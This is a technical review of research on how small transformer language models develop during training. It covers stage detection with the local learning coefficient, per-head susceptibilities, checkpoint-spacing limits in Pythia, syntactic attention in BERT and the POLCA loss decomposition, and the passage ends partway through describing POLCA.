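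Researchers identified a change for eight of the ten stages, and at least six of those changes were of kinds already known. Elhage and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a transformer can predict bigrams without any attention layers, that a single attention layer can use more distant tokens, and that two layers can form induction heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two-layer model behaves first like a transformer with no attention layers and then like one with a single attention layer. Someone who knew the earlier work could have guessed much of this sequence. Raventós and colleagues had also studied how regression transformers learn from their context.

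Studying the remaining two stages, LR3 and LR4, revealed the layer-normalization collapse, which seems to be a new observation about these models. Both stages are part of that one phenomenon, so the ten stages gave roughly one new finding. The collapse may explain why λ fell, but it doesn't explain how the model performs regression.

Most of the validation is also partly circular. Hoogland and colleagues based their language model on the ones in which Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads, and used scores designed to detect those heads. This tests whether the λ curve divides training at sensible places around a known mechanism, not whether someone could use the boundaries to discover an unfamiliar one.

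Every event during training falls in some stage, so the start of previous-token head formation in LM3 isn't strong evidence for the stage boundaries. The match at step 900 is better evidence because several separate measurements change at the boundary itself.

The layer-normalization result is less circular because the researchers had no established score for it. But they examined the embeddings, attention patterns and normalization weights over stages of 86,000 and 194,000 steps, and something was likely to change in that many steps. A useful control would be to place the same number of boundaries at random and see how often the measured changes line up with them.

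The preprint included a second detector that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The researchers tracked the principal components of the model's outputs and looked for turning points that appeared at the same time in different projections. In the regression model, these turning points supported the first three λ boundaries. In the language model, they interpreted one turning point as the model learning where words end and another as the model learning induction.

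The shape of the loss and the model's outputs agree, which is encouraging, but the researchers warned that random walks can also produce apparent turning points. Hoogland and colleagues left this analysis out of the version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Carroll and colleagues developed the method in their study of transient ridge.

Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language-model runs, which differed in their initial weights and batch order, and stages LR1 to LR5 appeared in all five regression runs. The main boundaries are therefore probably not noise in a single λ curve. These runs don't show whether the same procedure would find useful stages in other architectures or on other data.

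Hoogland and colleagues contrast λ with progress measures such as the restricted loss in the grokking experiments, because λ can detect a change before anyone knows what is changing. This advantage holds for finding the boundaries between stages, but to find out what happened within each stage, the researchers still needed bigram scores, attention scores and ablations, several of which depended on earlier mechanistic work.

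Comparing predictions at the start and end of a stage requires less prior knowledge. The model got better at completing words during LM1, and during LM3 and LM4 it showed the same improvement on the repeated name "Dursley" that Olsson and colleagues had seen. The comparison narrows the kind of text to study but doesn't identify the responsible heads, which the researchers found using the attention scores.

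Computing the main λ curve took 200 hours, more than 30 times as long as training the language model, which took about 6 hours on an A100 GPU. A version with fewer chains still took slightly longer than training. For a model with only 16 heads, it would be much quicker to ablate each head on repeated text. Using this much compute makes more sense for developing a detector for models where testing every combination of heads isn't practical.

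Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that λ for the whole model reveals only large-scale changes. They identified no change during LM5, which covers two-thirds of the language model's training steps. In three of the five runs, the procedure divided LM5 into more stages, but the estimates late in training were too noisy to draw conclusions from. Wang and colleagues estimated λ for individual attention heads in the same architecture and found that the heads were still changing during LM5.

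## From the time of a change to its place in the network

To find where in the network a change happens, Wang and colleagues estimated λ for one attention head at a time. They used the two-layer language model and training run that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5, so they could compare each head's history with the whole model's.

### Measuring one head on one kind of data

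The refined LLC makes two changes to the volume definition. Only the weights of a chosen component C may move, while all the others stay fixed at the checkpoint. The loss may also come from any data distribution q′, such as computer code, instead of the training data. If V(ε) is now the volume of nearby settings of C whose loss on q′ is within ε of the checkpoint's, then

λ(C, q′) = log₂[V(ε) / V(ε/2)] in the limit as ε goes to zero.

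The result is the weight-refined LLC if q′ is the training data, and the data-refined LLC if C is the whole network. Wang and colleagues estimated it by letting the SGLD sampler update only the weights in C and computing the loss on q′.

The refined λ values for separate heads don't add up to the λ of the whole network. With the earlier loss (u + v)², λ is 1/2 for both parameters together, but also 1/2 for each parameter alone with the other fixed. Measuring one parameter with the other frozen ignores the frozen parameter's ability to compensate for changes in the first. Similarly, a head's refined λ can't show that a second head could perform its function.

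As with the unrefined estimates, Wang and colleagues can't vouch for the absolute values in a transformer. They do expect the estimates to rank heads correctly by λ.

### Heads that develop differently

Wang and colleagues first worked out what each head does at the end of training, so that they could compare the curves with it. They ablated each head in turn, searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked what pattern each token belonged to. They write 1:6 for head 6 of the second layer, counting layers and heads from zero.

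| Type | First layer | Second layer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none | attends to the token before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none | attends to the current token |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 | continues repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 | predicts memorised sequences |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "prevent … from" or a pair of matching brackets.

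The weight-refined curves of all the heads start out similar and then diverge, and heads of the same type end up with curves of similar height and shape. Clustering algorithms, which sort curves into a chosen number of groups, divided the heads in much the same way. In the second layer, all four algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. The groups matched the head types less closely in the first layer, where asking for only two groups put the previous-token and current-token heads together with multigram head 0:0.

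This is a small-scale example of narrowing down where in the network to look. Even without the labels, the curves would have shown that two of the eight second-layer heads were unusual and worth examining first. The labels come from ablation, so they are a fair check on the curves. But Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and the usual measures of cluster quality weren't useful with only eight curves in a layer.

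Groups fitted to this run carried over to three further runs, with a few mistakes in the first layer. Some of those runs had no LM3 stage because the whole model's λ never fell, although Hoogland and colleagues had found LM3 in all five of their runs. The λ of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run, so the per-head curves were more consistent here than the whole-model curve that defines the stages.

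Wang and colleagues say they needed the training history to cluster the heads confidently, because the final values alone were not enough. The final values were still somewhat informative, since second-layer multigram heads with a higher final λ had memorised more sequences.

### An induction head that leans towards code

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical λ on the training data. Wang and colleagues then estimated λ on code from GitHub. They expected it to rise for induction heads, since code repeats variable names and syntax, and to fall for heads that had memorised phrases of ordinary English. Both predictions held, and λ was much higher for 1:6 than for 1:7. They inferred that 1:6 had specialised further, in the kinds of repetition common in code.

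They checked this by ablating each head and reading the passages it affected most. The passages the model predicted worse without 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters than those it predicted worse without 1:7. This supports the description "partly specialised to code", but the comparison is based on chosen examples, not a count.

The code curves also showed that 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6. Ablation supported this result more strongly. When Wang and colleagues removed one induction head and computed the in-context learning score, the score improved at about the time the remaining head's λ peaked on code. The apparently single event in the whole model's score was therefore two events, which a researcher who compared checkpoints only at the start and end of LM4 would have treated as one.

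Changing the data for the whole model is less informative than changing it for a chosen component. On Wikipedia text, children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages, the whole-model λ curve was close to a shifted copy of the original. Only code changed the curve's shape, making the induction stage stand out. The method can narrow the kind of behaviour to study, but only among the datasets researchers choose to test.

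### The multigram circuit

The multigram heads provide the strongest case for finding a mechanism this way. A single attention head can complete simple patterns such as "more … than", but longer patterns may need heads in both layers working together. Wang and colleagues reasoned that heads should start working together across layers around LM3, when the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model, and that this might displace some of the simple patterns the heads had already learned.

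To look for the displacement, they trained a separate one-layer transformer and estimated each head's λ on that model's predictions instead of on real text. A one-layer model can predict only simple multigrams, so this λ indicates how much of a head's weights those patterns constrain. This λ stayed close to the ordinary λ early in training, then dropped relative to the ordinary λ from around LM3.

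Many of the largest relative drops were unsurprising because they occurred in heads that had taken on other functions, such as induction. But the first-layer multigram heads also had some of the largest drops, even though ablation had shown that they were involved in predicting multigrams throughout. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads were no longer handling simple sequences themselves and were starting to supply information to the multigram heads above them.

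Three further measurements fit this guess:

- **Ablation at two checkpoints.** At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By step 50,000 these had gone from its list of most affected tokens, and it mattered mostly for closing brackets, as 1:5 does. Time spans ending in "ago" moved from 0:0 to 1:0.
- **Path patching.** Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads, saved the resulting output of 1:5, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. This isolates what 1:5 receives from those heads. On nested brackets, the loss began to rise at about the predicted time. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.
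- **Composition scores.** From LM4, the second-layer multigram heads read more from what the first-layer ones write, and these scores rose together.

The path-patching result is the most convincing of the three, because changing one route through the network has different effects on a task that should need that route and one that should not. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the circuit was the first for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

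The circuit is less fully explained than the induction circuit. Nobody has described what 0:7 writes or how 1:5 uses it to track nesting. Wang and colleagues mention a known algorithm that a transformer could use to recognise nested brackets, but they didn't compare it with these heads.

It's also unclear how much the search depended on training history. At the final checkpoint, ablating head 0:7 damages the same kinds of bracket as ablating head 1:5, a strong hint that the two work together. A researcher with only the finished model could have followed up that hint with the same path patching. The training history gave a reason to suspect the first-layer multigram heads and showed that their function had changed.

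### From complexity to response

A refined λ requires a separate estimate for each dataset. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how each head responds to a slight change in the data, and this response can be calculated for individual tokens.

Suppose the data change from the training distribution q to a mixture (1 − h)q + hq′, where h is small. Let ΔL be the loss on q′ minus the loss on q at the same parameters. The mixture multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting by exp(−nβhΔL), so settings that do relatively badly on q′ lose weight. The average of any quantity φ then shifts by about −nβh times the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβh gives the susceptibility:

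χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

For a head C, φ is the increase in the ordinary loss when only the weights in C move away from the checkpoint. To get a value for one token in its context, Baker and colleagues replace the loss on q′ with the loss on that token.

For example, suppose the sampler visits three settings of a head equally often, and these settings raise the overall loss by 0, 0.01 and 0.02. If the loss on some token, relative to the average token, rises by 0, 0.03 and 0.06 at the same settings, the covariance is 0.0002 and χ is −0.0002. Disturbing the head raises the loss on this token more than on the average token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. If the token's relative loss fell by those amounts instead, χ would be +0.0002.

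Baker and colleagues call the negative case expression and the positive case suppression, but their evidence doesn't fully support these names. They tested whether a positive χ means that a head's output directly lowers the token's score, and found no such relation. For the heads and datasets they plotted, χ also had a negligible correlation with the change in a token's loss after ablation. This means χ doesn't just duplicate ablation with more computation, but also that ablation doesn't confirm χ for individual tokens.

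Susceptibilities can separate uses of the same token. For head 0:0 on scientific papers, the values for "to" were positive where it was an ordinary English word and negative where it was part of a mathematical typesetting command.

### What the response matrix separates

Baker and colleagues collected these values in a response matrix, with a row for each sampled token and a column for each head. Using the same two-layer model, they sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. Each component pairs a pattern of tokens with a pattern of heads.

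| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Tokens that stand out | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings against word starts and spaces | all alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | induction patterns against word endings | the induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets | includes 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 |

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as the model having learned where words begin and end. Their estimator may also contribute to it, because it averages φ over samples in which only one head moves, but averages the token's relative loss over samples in which the whole network moves. This adds to the covariance a term equal to the average of φ times the gap between the token's average relative loss in the two sets of samples. If moving a single head barely affects the token, that gap is nearly the same for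 every head. Part of the first component could therefore reflect how easily disturbing the whole network spoils a prediction, which is weak evidence about any one head.

The second component is more useful. It set apart five heads: the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads. Someone looking for a circuit that spans the two layers would have 64 pairs of heads to test, but only six if they limited the search to these five heads. The same component also points to repeated sequences as the text to test them on.

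The component explains very little of the variance, but it was stable over ten fresh samples of tokens and identified the right heads in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. Those heads differ between runs. The induction head, for instance, is 1:0 in one run and 1:6 in another. That the component identified the right heads despite these differences is good evidence that it reflects real structure rather than noise.

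Baker and colleagues say the match is less clear for the third component. The three heads in the table are the ones that Wang and colleagues had linked to bracket-like patterns, but other heads also load on this component.

These results confirm mechanisms that researchers had already described, and earlier work supplied the labels for both the heads and the tokens. The main analysis uses only the final checkpoint, so the clearest narrowing of location among these studies comes from a new way to search the finished model, without stage detection. Baker and colleagues ran a second analysis over 29 checkpoints, using averages over whole datasets instead of single tokens. It again separated the induction heads from the second-layer multigram heads, which makes the result more robust but does not narrow the candidates further.

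### The spacing fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the token-level susceptibilities through training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it is a point in a 16-dimensional space. They plotted these points in two dimensions at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and coloured them by type of token.

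The points form a long, thin body because most of the variation lies along a single direction. At step 9,000 the colours are still mixed. By step 17,500 the body has thickened, and the induction patterns have separated from the word endings, which lie on the opposite side. Calculated independently of the picture, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens also rose between those two checkpoints, from 2.3% to 6.4%. The timing fits the rise of the prefix-matching scores in LM4.

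After seeing a known circuit appear as a change of shape, the researchers looked for other changes that might point to unknown circuits. The most obvious involved spaces, line breaks and similar characters. From about step 1,000, these tokens drifted towards one end of the body, and by step 9,000 some had split off into a separate cluster. The cluster later rejoined the body as a protrusion, which the researchers named the spacing fin.

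The tokens in the fin are spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out have more spaces before them on average, up to several hundred. The researchers concluded that the model develops some structure for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, possibly spread over many heads.

They checked this in several ways. The cluster stayed separate when they increased the number of neighbours in UMAP from 45 to 125. The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens, calculated without UMAP, also varied with the number of preceding spaces. The overall picture and its development were similar in three other training runs.

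These checks make it unlikely that the fin is an artifact of how the data were plotted, but they all use the same susceptibilities. The main analysis includes no ablation or patching experiment like the one that supported the multigram circuit. A graded response to the number of spaces also doesn't require counting, since a model that grew more confident after each extra space could produce one. The researchers acknowledge that they have no complete mechanistic explanation and that no small set of heads obviously encodes the fin.

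The fin is therefore a lead that narrows down what kind of behaviour to study, but not where in the network to look. The multigram circuit is closer to a finding. The tokenizer may also account for much of the fin, because it often encodes each space as a separate token. In the code that Baker and colleagues sampled, about a quarter of all tokens were single spaces.

UMAP can distort distances between far-apart groups, and it tends to draw points at an even density whether or not the data are evenly dense, so the researchers avoided relying on fine detail. When the fin detaches and rejoins the body, for example, the picture alone can't show whether anything in the network has separated or joined. The separation of two kinds of token is more trustworthy than the outline of the body, because the researchers could confirm it in the original 16 dimensions.

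### Changing the data to change the structure

If susceptibilities describe how structure responds to data, it should be possible to use them in reverse, by choosing a structure and working out which data would encourage it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this. Let dμ be a small desired change in the heads' average values of φ, and dh a small change in how heavily training weights each token. The response matrix χ, with heads as rows this time, links them:

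dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ† dμ.

The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target or comes as close as possible. A target that matches one principal component needs only a reweighting along that component's token pattern. Weakly coupled structures need larger changes. In the second layer of Baker and colleagues' standardised matrix, the first two components explain 99.14% and 0.39% of the variance, so moving the heads a given distance along the second takes a reweighting about 16 times as large as along the first. The equation holds only for small changes, so it is least reliable for these weak components.

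Wang and Murfet reweighted the data once, before training a language model with 3 million parameters. The induction circuit formed sooner when they gave more weight to the tokens that the second component associates with induction, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight.

A second experiment used a small bracket task with two possible solutions. One checks that the brackets nest properly. The other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it wrongly accepts "())(". On training data without such sequences, both solutions are perfect, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. With a posterior based on 1,000 samples, raising the λ of the unwanted solution by 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the other by about 32, ignoring the smaller terms.

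Wang and Murfet measured how each training sequence affected the λ of each solution. The sequences with the largest difference in effect were recognisable cases that were almost nested or almost equal in number. Retraining on suitably modified data changed the proportion of models that learned each solution.

These experiments change what the model learns during training, so they test causation in a way that measurements on a fixed set of checkpoints can't. The bracket experiment is the more informative of the two, because it used the measurements to choose between two solutions that the training loss can't distinguish. For the induction circuit, researchers could already use Aoyama and colleagues' results on repeated pairs as a guide. Reweighting by susceptibilities would have to work better than adding or removing repeated text to show that susceptibilities add something.

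The experiments also test the link between data and structure more than the link between a structure and its place in the network. If fewer repeated sequences lead to a weaker induction circuit, that supports the token half of the second component, but it doesn't show that the five heads are the right ones. Wang and Murfet stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar one for brackets and other delimiters. They treat these results as sanity checks, which seems right because neither shows that the model counts spaces.

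The bracket experiment also depends on SGD tending to find the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and offer their results as further support for it.

### Would searching the final model have been cheaper?

None of these four papers compares a search guided by developmental stages with a search of the final model alone, either in the effort required or in the number of mechanisms found. The closest is Wang and colleagues' comparison of the refined λ with the results of ablating every head at checkpoints throughout training.

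Ablation also distinguished the previous-token heads, the current-token head and induction head 1:7, and it showed more clearly that 0:0 was unusual for much of training. The refined λ was better at picking out 1:6. At the end of training, one version of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads in nearly the same order as λ. Ablation also generally took less compute, because it needs only forward passes through the network, while each refined λ took 800 sampling steps per head at every checkpoint.

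Susceptibilities take even more computation. The token-level values for a single checkpoint of the small model took about 200 GPU-hours, far more than training the model. The computation grows with the number of components, because each needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 to cover all 384 attention heads at one checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and about $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. They think a subset of heads might be enough in larger models. They also don't expect principal component analysis alone to find the interesting structure in those models, so searching them would require new analysis as well as more computation.

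## Changes missed between checkpoints and inside averages

Researchers who train their own small models can save as many checkpoints as they like, but those studying a larger public model have to use the checkpoints its developers released. If a change begins and ends between two of these, they can see that the model changed but not how. More checkpoints don't always help, because a change can also disappear when a measurement averages it with many others.

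### How much a schedule can resolve

Pythia is a family of public language models, each released with 154 training checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) lists them at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every 1,000 steps to 143,000. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so for most of training the checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

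Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to about step 1,190 to about step 2,380 on this schedule. Only one checkpoint, step 2,000, falls in that window. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a window of that length placed at random would contain two of them only 19% of the time.

The stages of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model provide another test. That model processed 102,400 tokens per step, so its stage boundaries can be converted to Pythia steps with the same token count:

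| Stage | Equivalent Pythia steps | Checkpoints inside |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–44 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| LM2 | 44–317 | 64, 128, 256 |
| LM3 | 317–415 | none |
| LM4 | 415–830 | 512 |
| LM5 | 830–2,441 | 1,000 and 2,000 |

If Pythia models developed at the same token counts, no checkpoint would fall in LM3, the stage in which previous-token heads begin to form. They probably develop later, because Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches delay induction heads when time is measured in tokens. Scaling by their formula moves LM3 to about steps 1,790 to 2,340, but that range contains only one checkpoint, which is still too few to show anything forming.

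Checkpoint spacing also limits how often a researcher can tell which of two events came first. Suppose the events happen s steps apart and the checkpoints are D steps apart, with s smaller than D. The checkpoints reveal the order only if one of them falls between the events, which has probability s/D if the events' timing is independent of the checkpoint schedule. For most of a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so two heads that form 200 steps apart have a 20% chance of appearing in the right order. Otherwise, they seem to form together. Interpolating between checkpoints can recover the order more often when both measurements rise smoothly, but not when they jump.

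Early in the schedule, each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the last, so the probability that a checkpoint falls between two events depends on the ratio of their times. If the later event comes at r times the step of the earlier one, the probability is log₂ r, which is 26% for r = 1.2.

Pythia's learning rate warms up over the first 1,430 steps. The warm-up ends inside the supposed induction window, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. If a model changes between those two checkpoints, the saved weights aren't enough to tell whether the change came before or after the warm-up ended.

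Some detectors miss the window completely. Wang and colleagues measure how well recent changes in the weights predict the next ones, which requires several evenly spaced checkpoints before and after the point measured. They start measuring at step 7,000, after 14.7 billion tokens, so that none of these checkpoints fall within the warm-up.

OLMo, another open model family, is less suitable for studying early training. Aoyama and colleagues report that it has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the first after 4 billion tokens, which implies batches of about 4 million tokens. For batches of that size made of 2,048-token sequences, their formula predicts that induction heads form at about 1.2 billion tokens, before the first checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues' estimate would put the first checkpoint in the middle of the transition. Either way, there is no partly trained model from before the transition.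 Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only available family with early enough checkpoints for their purpose. Before planning a study around a newer release, it is worth checking how many tokens its first checkpoint was trained on.

### What denser checkpoints revealed

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) encountered the spacing problem with Pythia-14M in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They measured one token's influence on another by how closely the two tokens' losses vary together over parameters sampled near a checkpoint. A susceptibility is the same kind of covariance, but between a token and a head instead of between two tokens.

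In the public checkpoints, the influence among tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128. It strengthened over the next 30,000 steps and then seemed to decline. But the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to show the transition in detail.

Researchers trained a Pythia-14M model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. This gave them about 200 checkpoints, compared with 31 in the public release over the same range. They used different hardware and the same data in a different order, so the new checkpoints don't directly show what happened between the original ones.

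For the new run, Lee and colleagues made test sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeats the first. No two sequences share any tokens, so the second halves of two sequences have little in common except that induction helps with both. In the denser checkpoints, the correlation between these second halves rose suddenly, peaked and then settled. Correlations involving the first halves hardly changed. The scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before the correlation did. The lead is probably small, because Lee and colleagues elsewhere describe the two as rising together.

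Widely spaced checkpoints would be most likely to miss the peak of a temporary change, such as transient ridge, because the change shows up only in checkpoints saved while it lasts.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a peak. Suppose the posterior gives probability π to an old solution and 1 − π to a new one. The covariance between the losses on tokens i and j then includes the term

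π(1 − π) Δᵢ Δⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the difference in token i's average loss between the two solutions. The term is largest at π = 1/2. It falls to 36% of its maximum at π = 0.9 and disappears once the shift is complete. It is also largest for the tokens on which the two solutions disagree most, so a peak could tell a researcher what kind of text to study. I'm less sure that this explains the measured peak, because a sampler that stays close to one checkpoint may never visit both solutions.

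The timing of an intervention also matters. In a separate transformer with 3 million parameters, induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. Lee and colleagues gave induction tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps, starting at different points in different runs. Upweighting in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it had little effect on when they formed, and between 4,000 and 4,500 it clearly sped up their formation. All the runs shared the same initial weights and data order, which isolates the effect of timing but leaves unknown how much the receptive period would vary if those were different.

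### Damaged files and missing records

A checkpoint can also contain the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues report that the file for step 116,000 of Pythia-1B appears to come from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly match each other, but the file between them differs from both. The error dates from the first upload, and nobody can repair it using the released files.

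A detector that compares neighbouring checkpoints would report two huge changes in a row here. One that compares across more checkpoints would have more of its measurements distorted. Wang and colleagues use five checkpoints of history and look five ahead, so they have to mask 7 of their 123 measurement points for this model.

A simple way to test a suspicious checkpoint is to compare the checkpoints on either side of it. If those two differ by about as much as other checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, the jump probably comes from a faulty file rather than from training. Comparing file hashes would also catch two steps that were accidentally given identical files.

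The training-loss log could fill some of the gaps, because developers can record the loss at every step with almost no overhead. But Pythia's public logs are incomplete. The 14M and 31M models have none, and the 1B log starts at step 2,001, so it misses about two-thirds of the supposed induction window. The 410M log joins records from two runs at step 35,000. The losses agree to within 0.019 where the records overlap, but I would still be suspicious of a small stage boundary at that step.

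### The cost of saving more

The released Pythia weights take 2 bytes per parameter, or about 2.8 GB per checkpoint for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The same arithmetic gives the cost of denser schedules for that model and for a hypothetical one with 70 billion parameters:

| Schedule over 143,000 steps | Checkpoints | 1.4 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pythia schedule | 154 | 0.44 TB | 22 TB |
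| Every 100 steps to 20,000, then every 1,000 | 324 | 0.92 TB | 45 TB |
| Every 100 steps throughout | 1,431 | 4.0 TB | 200 TB |
| Every step | 143,001 | 405 TB | 20,000 TB |

Saving extra checkpoints early in training only about doubles the storage. A checkpoint that can restart training takes more space, because it also has to store the two numbers that the Adam optimizer keeps for each parameter. Those two numbers and a higher-precision copy of the weight take 4 bytes each, so the total is 12 bytes per parameter instead of 2.

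Developers could also space the same number of checkpoints differently. If each of 154 checkpoints came about 8% later than the one before, roughly nine would fall in the induction window instead of one. (A few of the earliest would coincide, because steps are whole numbers.) But the last checkpoints would be almost 11,000 steps apart, so this schedule assumes that short changes happen early.

Aoyama and colleagues used roughly this kind of schedule for their own models. They saved only 30 checkpoints, at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. The nearby checkpoints are 10 million tokens apart for a run in which their formula predicts induction heads at 46 million tokens, and 100 million apart for one with a predicted time of about 410 million. In both cases the spacing is between a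 fifth and a quarter of the predicted time, which is useful when the timing varies so much between runs. These checkpoints were enough to fit their formula, but they didn't test the schedule against others.

Another option is triggered saving. The training program would keep the last few dozen checkpoints in temporary storage, deleting the oldest as new ones arrived. If a measurement that takes little compute, such as the loss on repeated text, changed quickly, the program would save the whole set permanently. The temporary storage matters because the trigger may not fire until the change is well under way. None of these studies tested triggered saving, and it could still miss a mechanism that nobody thought to measure, because the trigger has to respond to the change.

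Developers could also save the full training state every 1,000 steps and rerun only the interesting intervals. The supposed induction window covers less than 1% of a Pythia run, so rerunning it would take little compute. But repeating the original training requires the same data order and hardware that gives nearly reproducible results. Without them, developers get a new run, as Lee and colleagues did.

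### Two changes in one drop

Even with enough checkpoints, a researcher who looks only at the loss can mistake two changes for one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT models, which are masked language models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run. They followed two other measurements through this drop:

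- **Syntactic attention structure** is the tendency of some heads to specialise in grammatical relations. One head might attend from a noun to its adjective, and another from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues chose the best head for each relation and counted how often the word it linked most strongly was the correct grammatical partner.
- **BLiMP** is a test made of pairs of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher score.

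The attention measure rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to improve sharply only later, while the loss was still falling. The single drop therefore contained a change in the heads followed by a change in what the model could do.

Both measurements depend on knowing some grammar, but Chen and colleagues also estimated the model's complexity with a measure that doesn't. The estimate fell for most of training and rose between the two changes. Someone with no interest in syntax could have used that rise to pick out the same period, which is encouraging for general-purpose detectors.

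To date each change, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in a curve f:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If there is no checkpoint at the required step, the value is estimated from the neighbouring ones. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between checkpoints, so it can only put the break at a checkpoint. Suppose two scores are flat and then start rising steadily, one at step 20,600 and the other at 20,900. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps and Δ = 1,000, the formula dates both to 21,000. If they start at 20,400 and 20,700 instead, it dates them to 20,000 and 21,000. The true gap is 300 steps in both cases, but the measured gap is zero in the first and 1,000 in the second. Two changes with the same measured date may therefore have happened at different steps.

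### Does grammar need those heads?

The order of the two changes suggests that the specialised heads make the later gain possible, but it doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded strong attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
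|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The permanent penalty removed the sharp gain in BLiMP, which is good evidence that syntactic attention contributes to it. Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for grammatical capabilities. I think this is a little too strong, because the penalised models still scored 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also raises the loss when any head attends strongly to related words, so it may withhold useful information as well as prevent specialisation.

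The experiment also revealed a change that the ordinary loss curve doesn't show. When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss had an early break at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model learning a competing strategy. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Ending the suppression during that break produced the worst models, and when it ended even later, the usual surge in syntactic attention never came back.

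As with induction heads, researchers had already found these heads in finished models, and the training history mainly helped show what depends on them.

### Splitting a smooth loss curve

Chen and colleagues had a visible drop in the loss to investigate, but many changes won't produce one because, as Murfet points out, the loss averages over many subtasks. Suppose a model learns 100 skills one after another, each in 500 steps, and each accounts for 1% of the total fall in the loss. If the loss falls steadily while each skill forms, the overall curve is a straight line for 50,000 steps.

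Plotting the loss separately for each token can reveal some of these changes. But a single token may depend on several skills. To separate them, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which splits the loss by direction in parameter space as well as by token. It works as follows:

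1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, ignoring directions already collected. These are eigenvectors of the Hessian.
2. Between each pair of checkpoints, measure how far the parameters moved along each direction b. Multiply this by the slope of a token's loss in that direction, and add a correction for curvature. The result is the part of the token's loss change that POLCA attributes to b.
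3. Add up these parts over time to get a separate loss curve for every token and direction.
4. Drop the directions along which the average loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose loss rises, and sort the rest into groups with similar curves.

For example, suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction in parameter space and +1 along another. If training moves the parameters by 0.05 along the first and 0.1 along the second, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.1 and the second raises it by 0.1. The token's loss stays the same even though the parameters have moved along both directions.

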